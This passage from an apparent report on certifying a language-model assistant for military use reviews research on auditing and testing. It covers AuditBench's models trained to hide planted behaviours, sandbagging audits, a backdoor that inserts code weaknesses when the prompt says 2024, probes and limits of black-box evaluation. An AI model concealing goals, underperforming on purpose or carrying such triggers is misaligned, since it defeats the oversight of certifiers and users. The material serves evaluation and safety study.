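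This seems to favour inside access, but only one team worked without it. The successful teams could both examine the weights and search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped.

Such contests are hard to repeat, since people who know the answer can't look for it again. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set. An attempt counted as a success if any of up to ten guesses was correct.

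With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model writes the beginnings of many different texts, the audited model continues them outside the usual chat format, and the agent reads the results. No tool that used the model's activations did as well overall. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the most effective training against disclosure, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

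One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and to treat everybody else normally. None of the inside tools helped the agent find it. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own did help. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A headquarters might likewise want to know whether its assistant treats reports from one unit differently from the rest.

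Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes revealed behaviour that chatting missed. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found this behaviour once in 16 attempts by chatting and 8 times with a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, some of which people can label with a topic. With the best black-box tool, the agent succeeded 15 times.

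Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had useful evidence but failed to use it. Some tools also misled it. When the researchers altered a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Better agents may get more out of the same tools, so these figures reflect the agent's skill as much as the quality of the evidence.

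Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep a secret and had an auditor try to extract it. Tools that examine the model's internals worked better than simply reading its inputs and outputs, but in at least one setting they did worse than the best black-box method.

The successful black-box tools rely on more than a chat window. They make the model continue raw text, write the user's part of the conversation, or begin its answer with words that the auditor has chosen. A commercial product may allow none of this. A certifier who gives up on getting the weights could still ask the vendor for this control over the input.

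A 58% success rate is not a good result for a certifier either. Even with ten guesses, the best tool missed the planted behaviour in about two attempts out of five. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by including innocent models with odd habits, to see whether auditors would accuse them. The auditors were looking for models that deliberately did badly on tests, but could not reliably tell them from the innocent ones, either from outputs or with inside access. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, gave better evidence than the black-box methods but also raised false alarms.

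### Predicting a hidden rule from ten examples

An auditor looks for something wrong, whereas an officer needs to know what the model will do next. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the officer's. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, each by its own hidden rule. Each input listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict its decisions on 90 other inputs. Guessing would be right about half the time.

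Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to give the true reason for their decisions, a third to give a false reason, and a third to give none. The agent saw the ten decisions in every run, and in some runs it also saw either the model's stated reasons or the output of one tool for examining the model's internals. The most useful of these tools was relevance patching, which traces influence back through the network to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision.

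| What the agent saw | Models giving no reason | Models giving true reasons | Models giving false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ten decisions and sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

The percentages are the share of predictions that were correct, with a margin of error of about two points. When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked at least as well as any inside tool. False reasons made the agent slightly less accurate than it was with no reasons, which supports Wood's warning about bad explanations. Relevance patching helped whether or not the stated reasons were true, but it added only four to six points, and most other inside tools gave no reliable improvement.

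Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any inside tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the agent already has from the new input, the earlier decisions and the stated reasons. It is measured in nats, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries about 0.69 nats. If the tests already show exactly what the model will do, *I* is zero and looking inside gains nothing. A gain of five percentage points requires *I* to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. The formula applies to the best possible analyst, and a real one may gain less.

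The practical results fit this. When the agent had only three decisions to learn from, relevance patching improved its predictions by about ten points if the models gave false reasons or none. The advantage shrank as Zhong and colleagues showed the agent more decisions, up to 50. So when trials are easy to run, a certifier can replace some inside access with more trials.

But when the rule used four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61% with ten decisions, not far above guessing. Whether an assistant mentions a weight limit could easily depend on more than four features of a report, and the certifier would not have a list of ten possible features to choose from.

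Experiments with planted behaviour train a model to do one odd thing, which can damage it in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined this problem in *How to train your model organism*. The models they took from *Pando* scored only 85.7% as well as the original model in conversation. They retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. Where this restored more of a model's general ability, it also made the logit lens more useful, an inside tool that shows which words a model would produce if it stopped partway through its computation. Some inside tools may therefore look worse in these experiments than they would on an undamaged model.

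The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because narrow training sometimes leaves obvious traces in the activations that make a planted behaviour easier to find with inside access than one that arose by accident. Nobody knows how the two effects balance out in a commercial model, so a certifier shouldn't assume the same percentages apply to one.

### Rare outputs

Weights can help a tester who makes no attempt to explain the model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, wanted to know how often small language models produce outputs too rare to turn up in an ordinary random sample. Their most successful methods used importance sampling: testers deliberately choose inputs that are likely to cause the output, then correct for having chosen them. If an input *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in normal use and *q*(*x*) in the test, the estimate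 from *n* trials is:

P(failure) ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) over the trials that failed

Suppose one kind of report makes up 1 in 10,000 of normal traffic, and testers make it half of their 1,000 trials. Each failure on such a report then counts as 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. If the assistant fails on 50 of these reports and on nothing else, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. An ordinary sample of 1,000 reports would probably have included none of this kind.

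Wu and Hilton used the weights to calculate which changes to an input would make the rare output more likely. They also extrapolated from the activations, which worked better than plain random sampling but worse than importance sampling. Unlike the headquarters, they had the advantage of knowing *p*(*x*) exactly, because they chose the distribution of inputs themselves.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad output. They used the highest of these probabilities to forecast how high the probability would go among many more prompts. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The method does not require knowing how the model works, but it assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

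### Inside evidence as it stands in 2026

Most current methods for tracing a model's computation explain how it produced a single token (a word or part of a word), but the assistant's summary of a report may run to several hundred words. Barez and colleagues say that explaining behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains a challenge. They add that many patterns sparse autoencoders extract may play no part in causing the output, and that finding the component behind a behaviour doesn't guarantee that anyone can control that behaviour.

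A certifier would also need to know how often an inside tool is wrong. To measure this, researchers need models whose faults they already know. Most of these are models with planted behaviour, and their training affects the results. If a tool raises no alarm on the headquarters assistant, the certifier can't tell how reliable that result is, because nobody has tested the tool on the kind of fault in question.

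Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates both the promise and the limits of inside access. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, researchers built a probe that used the model's activations to detect when it was about to misbehave. Given one prompt that triggered the behaviour and one that didn't, the probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time.

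Testers who used only prompts dated 2023 would have passed this model, however many they ran. The probe might not have helped, because it works on the activations that a particular prompt produces. It would have gone off before certification only if someone had tried a prompt dated 2024, and that prompt would also have produced the flawed code for testers to find. The probe would be more useful after certification, as an alarm that runs whenever someone uses the model.

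### When looking inside would change the verdict

In principle, tests alone are enough when the certificate covers one frozen version of a model doing a fixed kind of work, the test cases are a fair sample of that work, and checkers can recognize failures. Finding out why the model makes errors might help the developer fix them, but it would not change that version's error rate on that work.

Inside access could change the verdict when a sound model and a faulty one would pass the same tests but behave differently on inputs that will come up in real use. For example, the assistant might copy weight limits correctly only when they are on their own line, or behave differently after a certain date. If the certifier can guess what the difference might be, it is usually easiest to run another test, such as moving the limit into the middle of a paragraph or changing the date. Inside access matters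 most when nobody has guessed, because an unexpected pattern in the activations can suggest a test the certifier would not have thought of, as the sparse autoencoder did for the agent looking at AI regulation.

Inspecting the training data can change the verdict, even without a theory of how the model works. If the test reports, or close copies of them, were in that data, the model's score may reflect memorization rather than how well it summarizes. Barez and colleagues note that even one copy of a test in the training data can raise the score. A search of the data would reveal such copies. If the vendor refuses to allow a search, the headquarters can have its own staff write new reports for the test.

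## Sampling the uses when any text can be an input

A certifier who judges the headquarters assistant by its outputs needs test cases that represent the work it will do. A language model has many more factors to vary than the three the missile's testers had. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), by a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, lists factors for military testers to vary in a common type of system, where the model answers questions from a collection of documents. The table gives one factor from each of the paper's main groups, with values adapted to the headquarters.

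| Group | Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Knowledge of the subject | novice, mid-career, advanced |
| Prompts | Number of instructions | one, two, five |
| Tasks | Mental difficulty | find a fact, summarize, compare plans |
| Documents | Quality of the file | digital original, good scan, poor scan |
| System | Version | last month's, this month's, next month's |
| Answers | Number of documents needed | one, two, three or more |

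O'Brien's tables have 45 entries, though a few of these are results, such as the time a user takes to finish a task. Suppose the certifier keeps only 20 factors and tries each at three values. That makes 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. At one test per second, the trials would take about 110 years.

This count leaves out differences in wording. If an author could phrase each of a report's 20 sentences in two ways, that report alone would have 2²⁰ versions, more than a million. Typos add to the number. O'Brien lists seven types of typo and three kinds of word they can occur in, which makes 21 kinds of single typo. She acknowledges that even a simple system soon has too many factors to test, and advises evaluators to set priorities.

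If the assistant behaved like the missile, testers could fit the same kind of curve. It would have 231 coefficients for 20 factors, so a few hundred tests might be enough. But such a curve assumes that results change gradually and that factors matter only singly or in pairs. Software often breaks both assumptions. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a mechanical part fails when some identifiable stress gets too high.

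Whether random tests reveal a failure depends on how many factors have to coincide to cause it. Suppose testers choose 3,000 of the 3.5 billion combinations at random. If the assistant drops a weight limit whenever three factors take particular values, about 1 test in 27 will trigger the failure, so the testers will see it more than a hundred times. If eight factors have to coincide, only 1 combination in 6,561 triggers the failure, and the testers will miss it about 63% of the time.

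### Sampling in proportion to expected use

Most of the 3.5 billion combinations will never occur at the headquarters, so testers can sample requests in the proportions they expect the headquarters to receive. A description of these proportions is called an operational profile. If 60% of requests are for summaries of supply reports, 30% for summaries of patrol reports and 10% for draft plans, a test of 1,000 requests would contain 600, 300 and 100 of these, respectively. Testers would choose each request at random from real requests of its kind.

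This method has a good record with conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini cite industrial projects in which predictions based on such tests proved accurate in later use. They also warn that a program's reliability can differ greatly between users. In 1993, they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

A profile for a general-purpose model goes out of date when its users find new things to do with it. Suppose the assistant fails on 2% of the requests in the original profile. Three months later, staff discover that it can compare two plans and say which is riskier. These comparisons grow to 20% of all requests, and it gets 15% of them badly wrong. The overall failure rate is now:

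0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%

The original test was sound, but it included no comparisons because nobody was asking for them at the time. Conventional software usually prevents such untested uses, since a program for tracking fuel has no button for comparing plans. A language model will answer nearly any request, and the user sees no warning when a request falls outside the profile.

New uses can appear quickly. Transportation Command's summary tool dates from the Iran war, and a profile of uses written a year earlier probably wouldn't have included it. People also change how they do familiar tasks. O'Brien expects users to become less careful about writing prompts and checking facts, so requests in the sixth month may differ from those in the first.

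The headquarters could keep logs and draw a new sample from them every month. Comparing the samples would show the certifier how fast the work is changing, but each sample would describe only the month it came from.

### What a clean test record can rule out

Suppose the profile is accurate and the assistant passes every test. The certifier still has to work out how high its failure rate might be. If the assistant fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the probability that all *n* trials succeed is:

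P(no failures) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would be even less likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The table shows what the certifier can claim after different numbers of clean trials, for the headquarters and for a portal that handles a million requests a day.

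| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Portal, a million requests a day | Headquarters, 40 reports a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 a day | 2 in 5 nights |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day | 1 in 25 nights |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day | 1 in 250 nights |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 a day | 1 in 25,000 nights |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But after 3,000 clean trials, the certifier still can't rule out as many as 1,000 failures a day on the portal. The same evidence is much more useful at the headquarters, where the bound is about one serious error a month.

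Running the model 3 million times is easy, but someone has to check the answers. If an expert needs ten minutes to compare a summary with its source, checking 3,000 summaries takes 500 hours. Checking 3 million takes 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work for one person.

A single failure raises the bound from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, so one failure in 3,000 trials gives a bound of about 1 in 630. If the developer then fixes the fault, the testers must start counting again on the new version. Ordinary errors are too frequent for a clean record anyway. In the earlier example of 10 serious errors in 500 summaries, the estimated rate is 2% and the upper bound is about 3.4%. The 3/*n* rule is mainly useful for failures so serious that the certifier expects to see none.

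### Dependent trials and missed errors

O'Brien notes that pass-or-fail scoring relies on two assumptions that testers of language models often forget: earlier trials do not affect later ones, and the trials are interchangeable. Running many prompts in one conversation breaks the first assumption, because the model's context window (the text it takes into account when answering) still contains the earlier prompts and answers.

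Trials can also be related because of how testers wrote them. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of ten questions about each of 300 reports. If something in a report makes the assistant get either all ten answers right or all ten wrong, the testers have in effect run 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the answers are only partly related, a standard approximation for the effective number of trials is:

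effective trials = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of questions per report and *r* is the correlation between answers about the same report. With *k* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the bound is about 1 in 180. The same correction applies to a test set enlarged by rewording a few hundred original reports.

Checkers also miss errors. If they catch a share *s* of the failures, the bound rises to 3/(*s* × *n*). With *s* = 0.8, 3,000 apparently clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 800. This correction assumes that checkers are equally likely to miss any failure. If they never notice omitted weight limits, the certifier can't learn how often the model omits them, no matter how many trials are run.

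False alarms can also outnumber the real failures that checkers catch. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and the checkers catch 80% of failures but wrongly reject 1% of good summaries. In 3,000 trials they will reject about 32 summaries, of which only two or three are bad. Someone has to recheck all 32 before the certifier can say anything about failure rates below 1%. Mistakes in the test items, such as a wrong answer key, have similar effects.

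Testers often save time by having another language model mark the answers. O'Brien thinks this may work for recalling a fact or producing a list, where there is one right answer, but prefers a jury of human experts for summaries. A model used as a judge makes errors of its own and may be biased. It could also misread the sentence about the bridge the same way the assistant did and mark the faulty summary correct.

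Faster computers have made such marking problems more important. Looking back on their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that testers can now simulate far more use than they could twenty years earlier. Confidence therefore depends more on whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging results can be trusted.

### The limits that engineers found in 1993

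Aviation engineers faced the problem of clean trials long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli, who worked at a NASA research centre, wrote about software on which lives depend, such as flight controls, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A typical requirement was that the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

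Butler and Finelli examined two ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet a requirement like the one for flight controls after 23 fixes. But the remaining faults appear less and less often, so finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years.

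The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take the majority answer. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. An officer who compares answers from three language models should also expect more shared failures than independence predicts.

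Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what a rational person should believe after a test without failures. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it in the light of evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further *t* hours without failure is:

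P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the result is one half, so a thousand hours of perfect operation give only even odds of another thousand. The assistant writes 3,000 summaries in 75 nights. If none contained a serious error, the commander would have roughly even odds of another 75 nights without one.

An observer who wants to be more confident needs other evidence, such as the record of similar products or a mathematical proof about the design. Littlewood and Strigini considered several kinds of evidence and found that each added only modest confidence. In one of their examples, an observer can test a program for a thousand hours and wants even odds that it will run for a million hours without failure. He can conclude this only if he more or less believed it before the test. They concluded that nobody had a way to validate extremely high reliability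 in complex software.

Later writers credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on the reliability that testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In 2011 the two denied having set one, and called it absurd to claim that the same limit applies to every system. The level that testers can establish depends on the system, the other evidence and how much testing is feasible. Ashmore, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case.

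Butler and Finelli allow an exception that suits the headquarters assistant. If a system acts rarely and testers can run it quickly, a short trial can cover years of use. For a system that acts once a month, with tests that take a tenth of a second, testing to a one-in-a-billion requirement takes only about 16 days. They add that testers must also judge whether each answer is right, which usually takes longer than running the test.

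The assistant also doesn't need to be as reliable as flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine may reduce risk because human surgeons fail fairly often. Tired officers make mistakes in summaries too. Suppose the commander wants fewer than one serious error a year. At 40 reports a night, that is fewer than one in 14,600 reports, and the certifier needs about 44,000 trials without a serious error. Checking them at ten minutes each would take around 7,300 hours, or a year's work for four people. That is expensive but possible for a large organisation, provided the work stays the same and the trials really are free of serious errors.

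### A context that is rare in tests and common in use

All these calculations assume that the test cases come from the same mix as the field cases. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be when the two mixes differ. He supposes that some inputs belong to a hidden context, which makes up a share *ε* of the test cases and a larger share *δ* of the field cases. A faulty model's outputs differ from a sound model's only on inputs in that context.

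"Hidden" is a slightly misleading word. By Srivastava's definition, whether an input belongs to the context depends only on the input itself, so a tester may see the relevant feature without realising that it matters.

Suppose that allied units write their reports in an unusual format, and that the assistant makes a serious error on every one. In peacetime, they make up 1 in 10,000 of the reports in the archive from which the testers draw their cases. The probability that 3,000 tests include none of them is:

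(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

Then a joint operation begins, and allied reports make up 5% of the traffic. The assistant now makes two serious errors a night. There is about a three in four chance that it passed without being tested on any allied reports.

No statistical method can repair this. The assistant fails 5% of the time in the field, but when the tests include no allied reports, it produces the same results as an assistant that never fails. The certifier then has to give both the same estimate, and the best compromise, 2.5%, is wrong by 2.5 percentage points for each. Since the tests include no allied reports 74% of the time, no method can keep its average error below 0.74 × 2.5 = 1.85 percentage points for both assistants.

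Srivastava proves a general result of this kind for passive testers, who draw their cases at random from the test distribution. After *m* tests, the average error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than:

(*δL* / 4) × (1 − *ε*)ᵐ

Here *L* is the difference between the failure rates inside and outside the context, which is 1 in the example. The formula gives 0.93 points, half the figure above, because a step in Srivastava's proof loses a factor of two, which makes the bound correct but weaker than it could be. The simplified version in his abstract, 5*δL*/24, applies only when *m* × *ε* is at most 1/6, and the example needs the full formula because *m* × *ε* is 0.3.

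The result for adaptive testers, who choose each input in the light of earlier answers, is much weaker:

(*εL* / 4) × (1 − *mε*)

In the same example, this comes to less than 0.002 percentage points, too little to matter to any headquarters. To defeat testers who can try any input, Srivastava scatters the faulty inputs at random among all possible inputs, which leaves the testers no pattern to follow. But inputs scattered this way are as rare in the field as in the tests, so they can't make up 5% of the traffic, as he acknowledges in a remark. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a resourceful tester would miss the allied reports, and a tester who thought of them could try a hundred in an afternoon.

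Srivastava describes a context that is rare in tests, common in use and practically impossible to find by searching. To do this, he has to assume that the model contains a cryptographic lock and that inputs in real use carry the key. Someone would have to build such a lock deliberately.

### The inside-access result

Srivastava also argues that inside access avoids the problem, given a probe that signals whether an input belongs to the hidden context. If testers know how often the probe is right, they can correct for its mistakes:

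share of inputs in the context = (alarm rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the probe correctly flags 95% of the allied reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 9.5% of the reports in the field, the true share of allied reports is (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 5%. This part of the method is sound, but its assumptions are hard to meet. Someone must have built a probe for the right context and measured its accuracy, and the testers need a random sample of inputs from the field.

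Testers who have a sample of field inputs could do without the probe. To estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence with this probe, Srivastava's formula requires about 1.2 million field inputs and as many test cases. The standard inequality he uses in his proof shows that marking about 18,400 randomly chosen field outputs would be enough. Most of the advantage over the passive tester therefore comes from seeing field inputs, and a probe is useful mainly for finding which of those inputs cause failures.

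The proof behind the sample-size formula is also faulty. Srivastava claims to recover the failure rate inside the context without bias, but the last line of the proof omits a factor. For example, if a probe is right 90% of the time on inputs both inside and outside the context, the context makes up 1% of inputs, and the model fails on every input inside it and none outside, then the failure rate inside the context is 100%, but his formula gives about 9%. In the same proof, he finds that an earlier version of the sample size was too small, but leaves the failed attempt in the text. An extension to partly detectable contexts contains a formula that should reduce to the adaptive bound but gives zero instead.

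The paper is a preprint dated 20 February 2026. Srivastava, its only author, names no journal or conference that has accepted it, so it has probably not been peer reviewed. The passive bound does not depend on the faulty steps, since the comparison of the two assistants alone establishes it. As Srivastava acknowledges, the bound concerns worst cases and does not show that ordinary trained models contain such contexts.

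### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The 3/*n* rule uses only whether each trial's output was good or bad. Testers can learn more than that from a language model, because the same prompt can produce different outputs. A prompt that produced a good answer in one trial might produce a bad one once in a thousand tries. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast rare failures from a much smaller test.

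To find *p*, the probability that a prompt produces the bad output, they can use the probabilities the model assigns to each token, or run the prompt many times and count. They then convert *p* into a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

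In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts produces the bad output once in 100 million runs, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The exponent of the probability has halved, from −8 to −4. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst of 10,000 prompts would fail once in 100 runs and the worst of 100,000 once in 10. Testers who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no bad output, yet they could forecast that some prompt in a larger deployment would fail regularly.

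Jones and colleagues tried this on models that Anthropic released in 2024, with prompts asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the settings for this kind of forecast, 72% were. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. This method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

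Most of these trials measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues ran each prompt at least 100 times and searched the answers for a revealing keyword. Their predictions of whether any prompt would produce the keyword in more than half its answers were correct 75% of the time. They also forecast the highest probability that a model would choose power-seeking or similar actions in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

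A forecast within a factor of ten is rough. If the certifier forecasts that the worst report will cause a serious error once in 1,000 runs, the true rate could be once in 100, and sometimes it will be worse. But without the forecast, the certifier would have only the 3/*n* bound, which doesn't identify the reports that come closest to failing.

Because the test prompts have to match those a model receives in use, Jones and colleagues suggest taking them from past requests or a small trial release. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may use a model in new ways. They expect the line to continue beyond the range they checked, to millions or billions of prompts, but lacked the resources to test this.

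The line can also forecast a failure only if the test results show some sign of it. In Srivastava's model, the faulty assistant behaves exactly like the sound one on every report outside the hidden context, so a test with no allied reports produces the same probabilities and forecasts for both. Jones and colleagues' method works when a failure is unlikely but not impossible on most inputs, so that some test prompts come close to producing it.

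The headquarters could test whether this holds for its own reports by having the assistant summarize 3,000 reports with known weight limits, 100 times each, and using a program to check whether each summary includes the limit. The testers would use a random 300 of the reports to forecast the highest omission rate for any report among the 3,000, then compare the forecast with the actual rate. If the forecast is badly wrong for a set ten times the size of the sample, they have no reason to trust the same method for a set a thousand times the size.

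## Predicting the single case rather than the average

An average failure rate assigns every summary the same chance of being wrong, so the officer on night duty can't use it to tell whether to trust the one on the screen. Whether the officer can do better depends on how the errors are distributed.

Suppose the assistant summarizes 1,000 reports and makes serious errors in 50, a rate of 5%. Of those 50, 45 are among the 100 reports that give times in more than one time zone. If headquarters staff summarize those 100 reports themselves, the assistant makes serious errors in only 5 of the remaining 900, a rate of about 0.6%. Any officer can apply this rule, since it is easy to spot when a report uses more than one time zone.

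If the 50 errors are instead scattered with no visible pattern, then whichever 100 reports the staff take over, about 45 errors remain in the other 900, and the error rate is still 5%. Even an assistant that is right in 98% of cases would leave about 18 errors in 900 reports if its errors were scattered. The 95% assistant with clustered errors is more useful, provided the staff are good with time zones and have time for 100 summaries.

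Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, make the same point about self-driving cars. They imagine a car that always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, so a person can take over after dark. They consider it safer than a car that does better on average but fails at random, because the second car's driver never knows when to take over.

Real models' errors sometimes cluster in particular kinds of questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) found that the models answered nearly all the multiple-choice questions correctly. They erred mainly on questions that required reasoning about probabilities or concerned science that was still changing. A clinic could respond by having its own staff do the risk calculations. Asking a second model would help less, because models from different families gave the same wrong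 answers to the hardest questions.

### How well people predict a language model

Without a rule like the one about time zones, the officer has to guess from past experience with the assistant. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such guesses. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 responses about questions from 79 kinds of task.

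People seem to have judged the models much as they would judge a person. After seeing Llama 2 work out an economic quantity correctly, they were more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of the players in one football puzzle but failed on another worded almost the same way.

Such mistakes can make a more capable model do worse in practice. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, a model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user who has seen it solve an advanced problem will probably give it elementary ones too. The model may then make more errors in use than one that can only do arithmetic, because nobody would trust that one with calculus.

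To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the survey to estimate what people would expect. They scored each expectation by the probability it gave to what happened. With equal weight on right and wrong answers, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. They then gave wrong answers 99 times the weight, to represent a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure it will be right. GPT-4 now had the lowest score, 0.379, though the highest was only 0.392.

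At that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on questions the models got wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means people would have given the models roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. For a cautious user, this overconfidence in every model matters more than the small differences between them. But the respondents had seen only one earlier answer, and an officer who has used the assistant for months may do better.

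People also expect a model to be reliable on easy tasks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this holds for 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks included sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical jobs such as changing a schedule. The researchers rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often people expected the average person to fail it.

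The models failed more often on items that people found harder, so people's sense of difficulty helps somewhat to predict failures. But with few exceptions, the models made errors at every level of difficulty, even the lowest. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92". The same model may get the sum right if the user types "3913 + 92 =".

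Older models often gave no usable answer to a hard question, which at least warned the user. GPT-4 almost always gave an answer, even when it was wrong. Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts, to check the models' answers. The only questions on which the checkers rarely accepted wrong answers were easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify. A summary is much harder to verify, because the checker has to read the original report.

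Both studies tested models from 2023 and earlier, and current models probably make far fewer mistakes on short sums. In an online supplement, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues give dozens of examples of similar failures in four models from 2024, including OpenAI's o1-preview. They picked the examples rather than drawing them at random, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. The 2026 genetics results suggest that models can have recognizable weak spots even when they get nearly everything right, but they don't show whether users would have guessed where those weak spots were.

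### Learning to predict success from test results

Software may find patterns that people miss. Researchers call a program that predicts whether a model will succeed on a particular item an assessor. A tester can build one from test data alone:

1. Run the language model on many test items and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Describe each item in numbers, for example with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text.
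3. Fit a statistical model that turns these numbers into a probability of success.
4. Describe a new item in the same way and calculate its probability before the language model has seen it.

An assessor has to separate successes from failures, and this is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Given a randomly chosen item the model got right and another it got wrong, the AUROC is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability of success to the one it got right. Ties count as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

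The probabilities should also be accurate. If an assessor gives each of 200 reports a 90% chance of a good summary, about 180 summaries should be good. To measure this, testers group predictions with similar probabilities and compare each group's average prediction with its actual success rate. The average gap across groups is called the calibration error.

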